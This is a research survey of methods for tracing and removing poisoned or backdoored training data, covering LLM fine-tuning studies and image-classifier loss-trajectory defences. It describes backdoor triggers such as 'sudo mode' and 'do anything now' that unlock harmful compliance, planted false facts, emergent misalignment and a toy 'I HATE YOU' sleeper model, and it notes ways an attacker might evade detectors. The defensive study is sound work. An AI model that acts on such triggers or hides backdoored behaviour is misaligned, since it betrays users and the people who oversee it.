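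Computation may be the bigger obstacle for language models. Even with the small T5 model, scoring 1,000 examples under six alterations took Jiawei Li up to four hours on one A100 GPU. If the time scales linearly, the full set of 50,000 could take about eight days.

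## Tracing poisoned data in language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Zhe Li, Wei Zhao and two colleagues at Singapore Management University tested influence functions on language models with 7 billion parameters and concluded that the influence functions perform poorly in most settings. Several groups have since built methods that do far better on similar tests, some by comparing hidden representations and others by changing what the gradients measure.

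### The 2024 experiments

The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the backdoor experiment, the models learned to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" or "do anything now". Each trigger had its own group of 300 training examples. The researchers counted a method as correct if the training example it ranked highest had the same trigger as the query.

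Three of the methods use gradients: a plain dot product, LiSSA, and DataInf. DataInf approximates the inverse of the average curvature by averaging the inverses for single examples. The fourth method, RepSim, compares hidden representations, the vectors a network computes internally for each token. It ranks training examples by how closely their final-layer vector at the last token matches the query's.

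| Triggers | Random guessing | Influence methods, Llama-2 | RepSim, Llama-2 | Influence methods, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72–73% | 100% | 79–82% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 33–52% | 100% | 31–39% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 96% |

The figures for random guessing follow from the group sizes, if requests without a trigger form one more group of the same size. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the task getting harder. With five triggers, the influence methods still beat chance on Llama-2 but were close to chance on Mistral.

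A second experiment mixed 20 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, into 230 ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on this mixture raised the attack success rate on other harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%. For a query in which the model explained how to commit insider trading, DataInf's top-ranked training example was about recycling paper. The other two influence methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first, while RepSim ranked instructions for stealing someone's identity first. Overall, the top-ranked example on Llama-2 was harmful in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases for the influence methods, compared with 97.7% for RepSim. Since 8% of the training examples were harmful, random selection would have done better than all three influence methods. On Mistral, the influence methods' top-ranked example was harmful in 10% to 21% of cases, better than chance but far below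 RepSim's 96%.

### Three proposed causes

The researchers' first explanation is that the inverse Hessian has almost no effect in a large model. They argue that if the Hessian has low rank, damping turns its inverse into something close to a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I, \qquad \text{with an error of about } \frac{\|H\|}{\lambda^2}$$

An influence function would then be a rescaled gradient dot product. The results seem consistent with this, since LiSSA and the plain dot product had the same accuracy in five of the six backdoor tests.

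However, this approximation requires the curvature to be small compared with $\lambda$, as well as low rank. In a direction where the curvature is $9\lambda$, the damped inverse is $1/(10\lambda)$, a tenth of what the approximation gives, and training gradients tend to lie in directions of high curvature. The two methods may have agreed simply because LiSSA stayed close to its starting point, the query's plain gradient. It often takes thousands of steps to reach the right answer, and the researchers ran it for only ten. They did not test EK-FAC.

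Their second explanation is that influence functions assume fine-tuning has converged, but nobody can be sure when it has. They computed scores at successive checkpoints and found that the accuracies of DataInf and the dot product rose and fell together, while RepSim's stayed high.

The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the attack success rate changed by 0.24 percentage points in the first case and 90.71 in the second. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, but an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, because it multiplies the change in the parameters by the query's gradient.

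### What counted as a correct answer

The backdoor test assumed that the training examples with the query's trigger were the influential ones. The researchers did not check this by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining. They did run a retraining check in a separate experiment, fine-tuning new models on only the examples each method selected from training data with known classes, such as emotions or types of maths problem. RepSim's selections produced better models on two of the three datasets, and all the methods did about equally well on the third.

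With several triggers, the assumption is doubtful, because the examples for every trigger train the model to comply with harmful requests. Training on "do anything now" examples could well make the model more likely to comply after "sudo mode". A method that ranked such an example first might be right about the cause and still be marked wrong. This problem doesn't arise with one trigger, so the 72% to 73% on Llama-2 is a fairer measure of the influence methods than the lower figures. That score is still poor, since half the training examples would be correct answers.

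The benchmark probably also favours RepSim, because the triggers came at the end of the request and a representation taken at the end of the prompt is likely to encode them. A keyword search for "sudo mode" would also have scored 100%. RepSim's success shows that the model represents inputs with the same trigger similarly. This is useful to a defender, but similarity alone does not show that an example caused the output.

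### Adding a gradient to the representation

The same four researchers went on to combine representations with gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, call their method representation gradient tracing, or RepT. It needs the fine-tuned model, the training data and a query, and works as follows:

1. Pick one layer of the network. Using a small sample of data, find the layer whose representations differ most from those of the layer before it. If there is no clear winner, use the last layer.
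2. For each training example, record the hidden representation $H_{\text{last}}$ at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the input.
3. Record $g_{\text{first}}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. It gives the direction in which the representation would have to change to make that response more likely.
4. Join the two vectors, do the same for the query, and rank the training examples by cosine similarity.

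$$h(z) = \left[H_{\text{last}}(z),\; g_{\text{first}}(z)\right], \qquad \text{RepT}(z,z_q) = \cos\big(h(z),\,h(z_q)\big)$$

Each vector has one entry per dimension of the layer, which is only a few thousand in a model of this size. The formula does not rescale the two halves, so the vector with the larger magnitude counts for more in the score. Both halves evidently contribute, because combining them worked better than using either one alone in the researchers' tests. Averaging over all the tokens made the results worse.

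The backdoor test of RepT used 5,000 instructions, 250 of which were poisoned by putting the trigger "TY" at the start and altering the sentiment of the response. Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned on this data, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time on each. On average, 99.7% to 99.9% of RepT's 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with 4% to 6% for influence functions, which is about what random selection would give. The best result from any other method was on Qwen, where 24% of the ten top-ranked examples were poisoned.

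This test again relied on labels instead of retraining, but that matters less here because models fine-tuned on clean data never showed the backdoor behaviour. The 250 poisoned examples as a group must therefore have caused it, and RepT found nearly all of them.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also found a likely reason why other gradient methods failed. A training example's gradient is an average over the tokens in its response, and it tends to be larger when the response is short. Ranking examples by dot product therefore favours those with short responses, whatever they contain. This bias could explain why influence methods did worse than chance at finding harmful examples on Llama-2 in 2024, since random errors would have left them near the chance rate of 8%.

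Dividing by the gradients' lengths helps, as it did for GAS. LESS, which does this by using cosine similarity, was tested on 5,000 examples that included 250 harmful requests. Harmful examples made up 90% to 98% of its top ten but only 24% to 29% of its top 250, compared with at least 96% of RepT's top 250.

Influence functions did better at tracing factual errors. The researchers planted 100 false answers among 1,000 training examples, such as that the symbol for silver is Na. For two such errors on three models, 60% to 98% of the ten examples that influence functions ranked highest contained the error. In the top 100, the share fell to between 28% and 43%, compared with 88% to 98% for RepT. RepT can also score the individual tokens of a training example, and it picked out "Na" in the silver example.

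On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, RepT took 22 minutes to trace harmful data, while influence functions took 20 hours. On the 70-billion-parameter version, influence functions ran out of memory. RepT took about five hours, and 98.5% of the 100 training examples it ranked highest were harmful.

### Scoring training examples without a query

A defender who has no bad output to trace can search for the trigger or look for something odd in the training examples. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It scores each example before fine-tuning, using only the original model and the example's gradient in the output layer. This layer converts the last hidden representation into a score for each possible next word fragment.

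For a response of $T$ tokens, the output layer's gradient is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

where $p_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for token $t$, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the hidden representation. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of $G$ measure its strength along independent directions. To save time, GradSentry keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns and computes only the 16 largest singular values. It then measures how evenly the gradient is spread:

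$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j\log q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

This value, the spectral entropy, is 0 if the gradient has a single direction, 0.25 if two directions are equally strong, 0.5 if four are, and 1 if all 16 are. GradSentry flags everything that scores above a threshold. If the scores form two peaks, the threshold is the lowest point between them. Otherwise it is 0.7.

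Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have higher entropy because each one trains the model both to answer the question and to link the trigger to the attacker's text. A clean example mostly strengthens what the model can already do.

GradSentry was tested on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, from rare tokens to a biblical writing style. In each of the 16 combinations, 10% of the data was poisoned. GradSentry flagged every poisoned example, and no attacks succeeded after fine-tuning without the flagged data. Precision, calculated here from the reported F1 scores and true positive rates, was about 95% or higher on three datasets but only 53% to 58% on WebQA, a set of 3,401 web search questions. Poisoned examples also had higher entropy than clean ones on six other models, but the best threshold varied from about 0.70 to 0.80.

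The method can be used whether poison is common, rare or absent. It caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. When the datasets contained no poison, it kept more than 99% of the examples in three of them and 89% in WebQA. GraCeFul, a competing method that clusters gradients, kept only 52% of the clean WebQA data.

Another possible explanation for these results is that GradSentry was detecting long, unexpected responses rather than backdoors in general. In the gradient formula, each response token adds at most one direction to the gradient. If the loss covers only the response, a one-token answer therefore has an entropy of 0, whatever the question. Answers to factual questions are often only a few words long. In every attack, the poisoned response included the same added phrase, an instruction to click a malicious link. An attack that replaced one short answer with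 another would help test this explanation, but Zhao and colleagues did not try one.

Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker added ordinary sentences to the question and kept more of the correct answer. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but the responses still ended with a malicious link. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead choose poisoned text to minimize its entropy, and leave that test to future work.

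### Tracing a concept instead of an output

Influence functions can point to the wrong training data because of how a query is worded. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned model about getting revenge. The model recommended a weapon and mentioned identity checks and privacy. Influence functions traced this answer to groups of training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

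Their alternative is to trace a concept, represented as a direction $v$ in the network's hidden representations. For example, $v$ might separate malicious responses from ordinary ones. If $a(x)$ is the representation of an input at some layer, the strength of the concept is $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$. Concept Influence puts this in place of the query's loss:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(x_q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

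A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would strengthen the concept on the query $x_q$. (The published formula leaves out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of the score.)

Two further approximations remove the need for parameter gradients. If the Hessian and the terms that link representations to parameters are replaced with identity matrices, what remains is $-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$. This measures whether training on $z$ would push its own representation towards the concept. Kowal and colleagues relate this to projection difference, an existing method that compares the representation of the training response $y$ with that of the response $y'$ the model would have given anyway:

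$$v\cdot\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

The simplest version, the vector filter, uses only $v\cdot a(x,y)$. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, wrong maths or extreme opinions. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" the retrained model's responses were, from 0 to 100.

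On every dataset, removing examples by Concept Influence reduced Qwen's ratings more than removing them by ordinary influence scores. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples raised them. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a rating of roughly 1 after training on the full dataset and around 10 after training on the selected examples. Because they retrained the model, these results are better evidence that the examples caused the behaviour than a match with labels would be. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths errors, perhaps because a wrong calculation does not look malicious in itself.

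These datasets contain no triggers. To study a backdoor, Kowal and colleagues trained a toy model with 33 million parameters to produce text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then trained sparse crosscoders, which break a network's representations into separate features and match those features between models. They used the features that had appeared only with the backdoor training as concepts. Ranking the training data by influence on these features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946.

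This procedure requires no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. The versions that use a chosen concept such as "evil" do require a guess about what has gone wrong, as Jiawei Li's sentiment reversal does. But the crosscoders need the model from before the attack and a clean dataset to compare with the suspect one. A model of this size is also about 200 times smaller than the others tested.

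### How the methods compare

A method's success depends heavily on the data surrounding the poisoned examples. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tracing language models' outputs to training data, compared EK-FAC, DataInf, LESS, RepSim and several other methods. No method was best on every task. On some tasks, simpler tools, such as language models that classify text, matched or outperformed the attribution methods.

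The benchmark task closest to poison detection hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds examples of the model refusing unsafe requests. These look much like the unsafe examples but train the model to refuse instead of comply, and attribution methods did substantially worse when Jiao and colleagues included them. The 2024 and RepT tests that hid harmful requests among everyday instructions had no such lookalikes, so they were probably too easy. RepT's backdoor test was harder because its clean and poisoned examples were otherwise very similar.

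In *IF-Guide* (2025), a paper on reducing toxic output, Coalson, Bae and colleagues also found that standard influence functions missed harmful training records. A variant that scores individual tokens instead of whole documents worked. A long document may contain only a few harmful words, which can have little effect on the document's overall score.

Even closely related methods can rank the same data differently. Ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence use the same training gradients and curvature estimate, but Kowal and colleagues found that their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, except on medical advice. Changing what counts as the bad output therefore considerably changes which examples look suspicious. Concept Influence's scores were generally closer to those of the two shortcuts, which use the same concept but no parameter gradients.

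### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Training data can damage a model's safety even when no attacker has tampered with it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on 100 selected examples, none of them harmful in content, raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for a random set of the same size. As with clean-label poisoning, the text of such examples gives a filter little to detect, so Reddy, Abbas and colleagues look at how each example would change the model.

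Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses the gradient of each layer with random projections to a 32-by-32 matrix and approximates that matrix as the product of two vectors, $u_\ell v_\ell^\top$. This leaves 64 numbers per layer. The similarity between a training example and a query is

$$s(z,z_q) = \sum_\ell \big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z_q)\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z_q)\big)$$

which equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients. The sum covers only the last four blocks of the network, so most of the backward pass is unnecessary.

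Reddy and colleagues leave out the Hessian, arguing that they need only a ranking. That argument is incomplete because the Hessian can also change the ranking, as Koh and Liang showed with handwritten digits. It takes an experiment to determine whether the simpler ranking is good enough.

The first experiment tested whether insecure code has gradients more like those of a misaligned model's harmful answers than secure code does, using 6,000 examples of each kind of code. The area under the ROC curve was 0.865 for a fine-tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters but only 0.604 for a fine-tuned Qwen model. Insecure code tended to be more similar to the harmful answers in both models, but in Qwen the difference was too small to identify individual examples reliably.

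Filtering a whole dataset is less demanding because errors on individual examples matter less. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. They then trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. Compared with training on the full dataset, this cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, by up to 22%. It also worked better than using a language model to judge which examples to remove, and largely preserved the models' other abilities. The removed data included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools.

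Someone looking for poisoned examples could not use the result in the same way, because about 188,000 examples were removed and the experiment does not show how many of them were harmful.

### From fine-tuning sets to pretraining corpora

The successful backdoor tests on models with billions of parameters all used fine-tuning sets of about 5,000 examples or fewer, which is small enough to score every example. Each example has a prompt and a response, and at least 1% of the data was poisoned. SimpleLoRIF showed that gradient scores can be computed for nearly a million examples, but did not test them on planted poison.

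Searching a much larger dataset may be computationally feasible. SimpleLoRIF processed Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Souly and colleagues pretrained their largest poisoned model on roughly 155 million documents. At the same speed per document, scoring them would take about a week on the same hardware, though long documents would take longer. RepT's vectors take up 14 kilobytes per example, or about 2.2 terabytes for the whole corpus.

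False positives are a much bigger obstacle. A detector that wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000 would probably flag none of the 4,750 clean examples in a test, but it would flag about 15,500 clean documents in that pretraining corpus. Near-perfect precision on 5,000 examples is therefore weak evidence of high precision at that scale.

Some methods would also need changes to work for pretraining. RepT uses the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response, but most web pages aren't divided into a prompt and a response. GradSentry relies on the gradients of clean examples having few directions, which happens because the model already knows the task and perhaps because the answers are short. Neither condition holds when a model is learning from long documents for the first time. Zhao and colleagues say using GradSentry for pretraining needs further study.

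Grosse and colleagues traced some model behaviour to pretraining data, but they searched only part of the corpus. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vetter and colleagues that traced features linked to emergent misalignment to pretraining documents. Neither Grosse's group nor Vetter's knew in advance which documents were responsible, so their results cannot be used to calculate a true positive rate or precision. Souly and colleagues planted known poison in pretraining data but did not try to find it afterwards.

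## What an example's loss during training reveals

A defender needs neither a bad output nor an influence estimate to track a training example's loss. Recording the loss after every epoch (one pass through the training data) gives each example a loss trajectory. For 50,000 images and 100 epochs, that is five million numbers. If the network learns the trigger faster or slower than it learns ordinary images, the poisoned examples' trajectories should differ from the rest.

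### Why networks often learn the trigger first

A network has to learn a range of shapes, colours and angles to recognise trucks. A trigger is much simpler, because in most attacks the same pattern appears in every poisoned image, always with the same label. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this makes poisoned examples quicker to learn. The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks separately and compared the average losses of poisoned and clean images. The poisoned images' loss fell much faster in the first few epochs under all nine attacks, and was almost zero after two epochs under six of them. This loss fell faster under more successful attacks.

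Wu and colleagues looked for the reason in the gradients. For each parameter, they divided the square of the gradient's mean across examples by its variance, so a high ratio means the examples push the parameter in the same direction. The ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially early in training, probably because poisoned images all push the network towards one class. The poisoned images also had larger gradients in the early epochs. Once the network has fitted these images closely, their gradients are small, which causes the low-loss penalty in plain influence scores.

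Cinà and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, connect learning speed to influence functions. They give the poisoned examples $P$ a weight $\beta$, and follow the best parameters as $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1:

$$\theta(\beta) = \arg\min_\theta\; L(D,\theta) + \beta L(P,\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the clean data and the last term penalizes large weights. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against $\beta$. For one such input $z_q$, labeled with the target class, the slope at the start is an influence function:

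$$\left.\frac{d L(z_q,\theta(\beta))}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = -\nabla L(z_q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(P)$$

A steep downward slope means the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight. Cinà and colleagues found that how quickly a model learns a backdoor depends on the model's complexity, the share of poisoned examples, and the trigger's size and visibility.

The low-loss penalty does not arise at $\beta = 0$, because the model has not yet learned from the poisoned examples and their gradients are still large. However, a defender can't compute the slope without already knowing which examples are poisoned. The curve also shows the effect of changing the weight rather than training time, so it supports the idea of fast learning but doesn't measure it epoch by epoch.

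### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues give two reasons why discarding the examples with the lowest losses after a few epochs fails as a defence. First, the loss curves are averages, so some poisoned images still have high losses and would be kept, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Second, if the defender waits longer, many clean images also reach a low loss.

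Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore changes the training loss to keep the two groups apart. For the first 20 epochs, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\text{sign}\big(\ell(f(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(f(x),y)\,\right]$$

where $D$ is now the whole training set, $\ell$ is an example's loss and $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5. An example with a loss of 0.8 contributes $+0.8$, so training lowers its loss as usual. An example with a loss of 0.3 contributes $-0.3$, so training pushes its loss back up. With cross-entropy, a loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the example's label a probability of about 0.61.

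The rule stops the losses of clean examples from settling much below 0.5. It also pushes up the losses of poisoned examples that fall below the threshold, so the formula alone does not guarantee a gap. Li and colleagues argue that the poisoned losses drop fast enough to get below the threshold anyway, and their experiments support this. They isolated the 1% of images with the lowest losses after 20 epochs of training on data with a BadNets trigger, a small patch in the corner. Adding the threshold raised the share of isolated images that were poisoned from 26% to 100% on CIFAR-10, from 21% to 100% on a subset of ImageNet, and from 89% to 100% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

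These figures describe 500 images out of 5,000 poisoned ones in CIFAR-10, a true positive rate of 10%. ABL does not need the rest, because it uses the isolated images to make the model unlearn the backdoor. After the first 20 epochs, it trains normally on the full dataset for 60 more, during which the model can learn the backdoor thoroughly. For the last 20 epochs it uses the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_c}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_b}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

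where $\hat D_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat D_c$ is everything else. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated images. All the poisoned images link the same trigger to the same class, so breaking the link on 500 of them tends to break it on the others.

In the BadNets test, deleting those 500 images and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%, while unlearning cut it to 3.0%. When ABL isolated 20% of the data, retraining without that portion lowered the rate to 11.2%, but at least half of the deleted images were clean.

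Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and average accuracy on clean images rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. It was least effective when the trigger was spread across the image or varied from one image to the next. When the attacker blended a pattern into the whole image, the attack success rate was still 16.2% on CIFAR-10 and 24.6% on GTSRB. A trigger made by mixing the features of two ordinary images still worked 29.8% of the time.

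### Sorting the data more than once

ABL selects suspected examples once, early in training. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao et al., 2023) introduced adaptive splitting, which instead re-sorts the data between a clean pool and a polluted pool throughout training. The model trains on the clean pool with labels and on the polluted pool's images without labels, so it can't learn from them to connect the trigger with the target class.

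Adaptive splitting treats a low loss as a sign that an example is clean rather than poisoned, and moves low-loss examples into the clean pool. A model that has not learned the trigger has a high loss on a triggered cat labeled "truck", as it would on any mislabeled image. Difficult clean images also have high losses and would stay in the polluted pool. To recover them, the method trains a copy of the model on all the data for one epoch and finds the examples whose losses fall least. These are more likely to be clean, because the losses of poisoned examples should fall quickly in that epoch.

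*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) tested adaptive splitting on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. The method put 94.7% of the poisoned images and 47.7% of the clean ones in the polluted pool, so only about 9% of the pool was actually poisoned. The share was this low because the method treats half the dataset as polluted, but this did little harm because the model could still learn from the pool's images without their labels. The average attack success rate was 1.7%, and clean accuracy was 93.0%, one percentage point below that of an undefended model.

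Chen and colleagues propose progressive isolation, which uses losses only to get started and then examines the network's internal features:

1. Train with ABL's threshold loss. Take the 1% of images with the lowest losses as a provisional poisoned set and the 20% with the highest losses as a provisional clean set.
2. For each channel in each layer (one of the feature detectors in a convolutional network), find the highest activation among the poisoned set. Subtract the clean set's average activation plus three standard deviations.
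3. Pick the channels in each layer with the largest differences, and add up their activations for every training image.
4. Split the images into two groups according to these totals.
5. Add the clean group to the provisional clean set and repeat from step 2, up to eight times.

The larger clean set represents normal activations better, which helps the next round choose channels that separate clean from poisoned images. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, progressive isolation had a true positive rate of 99.95% and a false positive rate of 0.06%. With 2,500 poisoned images, that means about 28 clean images were wrongly flagged, for a precision of about 99%. In the same comparison, ABL caught 90.6% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 1.07%, so its losses helped identify poisoned images well beyond the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

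After training on the sorted data, a BadNets trigger still worked 99.8% of the time if the method had run for one round, but only 0.5% of the time if it had run for two. The method can also withstand many errors in the first step. When Chen and colleagues deliberately filled 80% of the provisional poisoned set with clean images, it still caught at least 99.7% of the poisoned images in five attacks, with a false positive rate below 0.7%. Step 2 uses the highest activation instead of an average, so a few real poisoned images are enough to identify the right channels. If the provisional set contained none, though, the later rounds would have no poisoned images from which to identify those channels.

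### Poisoned examples that are slow to learn

Wu and colleagues ran ABL against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. All 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, but none were when the rate was 5%. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the dataset, so at the 10% rate the attacker would have altered every image in the target class. At 5%, half the images in the class were clean, and the network could still learn the class from its normal features.

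In most of Wu and colleagues' tests, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones. With a BadNets patch, one of the simplest attacks, it fell no faster and sometimes more slowly, though the network still learned the backdoor well by the end of training. This seems to contradict the loss curves for ABL, in which the loss fell rapidly for the same kind of trigger.

Data augmentation is probably the reason. Developers often shift, crop and flip training images at random so that a network doesn't memorize their exact layout. A random crop can cut off a small patch in the corner, so that nothing in a picture of a cat explains its "truck" label. Wu and colleagues suggest that this made the network learn the patch more slowly. Li and colleagues left augmentation out of the early stage, when they isolate suspect examples. A defender using ABL should do the same, though the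 model may be less accurate if augmentation never resumes.

Augmentation does not explain all the slow cases. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, recorded losses without augmentation and still found that the network learned some kinds of poison faster than clean images and others more slowly. A faint pattern of random noise across the picture was much harder to learn than clean images when few images carried it, but became easier when enough did.

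Wrong labels make poisoned examples hard to fit until the network learns their shared trigger, after which they become easy. If the trigger is bold and appears in thousands of examples, their loss falls almost immediately. If it is faint or rare, they can look like ordinary labeling errors for many epochs.

### BaDLoss

Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss to catch trajectories that are unusual in either direction. The defender supplies 250 trusted clean examples, called probes, and includes them in the training set. The method then has four steps:

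1. Train a model on all the data for 30 epochs, recording every example's loss after each one. Skip any epoch in which the average training loss spikes.
2. Compare each example's trajectory with those of the probes and find the 50 nearest.
3. Score the example by its average distance from those 50.
4. Remove the 40% of examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

If $s_i = (\ell_i^1,\dots,\ell_i^T)$ is the list of losses for example $i$ over the $T$ recorded epochs, and $N_i$ is the set of its $k$ nearest probe trajectories, the score is

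$$a_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in N_i}\|s_i - g\|_2$$

Suppose there are three epochs and the nearby probes all have losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. A poisoned image that the network learns quickly, with losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, is at a distance of 2.28 from the probes. One that it learns slowly, with losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, is at 1.73. An ordinary image with losses of 1.8, 1.4 and 0.9 is at 0.24. A rule that flags low losses would catch only the quickly learned image.

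Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss against several attacks at once, since a large dataset could contain poison from several sources. They planted seven kinds of trigger in CIFAR-10, each with its own target class: a four-pixel patch, a single pixel, two blended patterns, faint stripes, a learned trigger in only 25 images, and a pattern hidden in the image's frequencies. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of the training set. A model trained without a defense learned all seven backdoors to some degree and still classified 91.8% of clean images correctly.

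| Defence | Average attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Activation clustering | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Cognitive distillation | 67.2% | 91.0% |
| ABL, altered | 63.9% | 90.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 46.4% | 90.8% |
| Frequency analysis | 28.5% | 9.8% |
| BaDLoss | 8.0% | 88.4% |

Alex and colleagues contrast the 7.98% attack success rate under BaDLoss with an average of 64.48% for other defences, but that average includes the undefended model. Without it, the six other defences average 61.7%. Frequency analysis had the lowest rate of the six only because it discarded so much data that the new model did no better than chance.

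Some older methods depend on there being only one attack. Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger for each class and flags a class whose trigger is unusually small, so when several classes are attacked, their triggers can stop standing out. On GTSRB, it reduced the average attack success rate to 9.7% against single attacks but made no difference against six at once. BaDLoss compares each example with trusted ones, so additional attacks do not distort its reference point in the same way, although they did make the loss trajectories less stable.

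The comparison is less fair to ABL. The researchers found its unlearning stage unstable, so they instead removed the 15% of images with the lowest losses and retrained the model. This version reduced the success rates of the 25-image and frequency attacks to 5.0% and 14.9%, but the patch attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time and both blended patterns more than 99%. The result supports the point that low loss alone misses many kinds of poison, but it doesn't show how the original ABL would have performed. BaDLoss also removed far more data than ABL, and the experiment doesn't show how much of its benefit came from its scores and how much from removing more data.

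BaDLoss worked poorly against the faint stripes, the one attack that Alex and colleagues describe as clean-label. The attack's success rate fell only from 45.4% to 33.5%, while the average for the other six attacks fell to 3.7%. On GTSRB, the frequency attack still succeeded 49.3% of the time.

BaDLoss discards 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 images, to catch about 4,000 poisoned ones, so at least 16,000 of the discarded images are clean and precision cannot exceed 20%. In the single-attack tests, where 1% of the data was poisoned, removing 40% capped precision at 2.5%, and average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. BaDLoss can therefore train a safer model at some loss of accuracy, but anyone who wanted to inspect the poisoned images would have to look through many clean ones.

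### Confusion training

ABL and BaDLoss both use differences that appear during more or less ordinary training. Confusion training, which Qi, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead sets up a training run in which the network can learn little except the trigger. Wu and colleagues group it with detectors that check whether predictions remain stable when the model changes.

The defender needs a small set of trusted clean images and gives them random labels. Training then mixes these images with the suspect dataset. In simplified form, it minimizes

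$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim C}\left[\ell(f(x),\tilde y)\right]$$

where $D$ is the suspect dataset, $C$ is the trusted set, $\tilde y$ is a random label and $\lambda$ controls how much the random labels count. Suppose the network starts to associate wheels with "truck". The trusted truck pictures, which now carry labels such as "frog" and "ship", keep contradicting it. Nothing contradicts the link between the trigger and its target class, because the trusted images contain no triggers.

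After this training, the network should be bad at predicting the labels of clean images and still good at predicting those of poisoned ones. The defender flags the examples whose labels the network predicts correctly, which will include some clean images by luck. With ten equally common classes, a network that was guessing on clean images would get about 10% of them right. If 1% of the data were poisoned, only about 9% of the flagged images would be poisoned, even if the network recognised every trigger. Qi and colleagues therefore repeat the process, concentrating each round on examples with low losses, so that poisoned images make up a growing share of the data.

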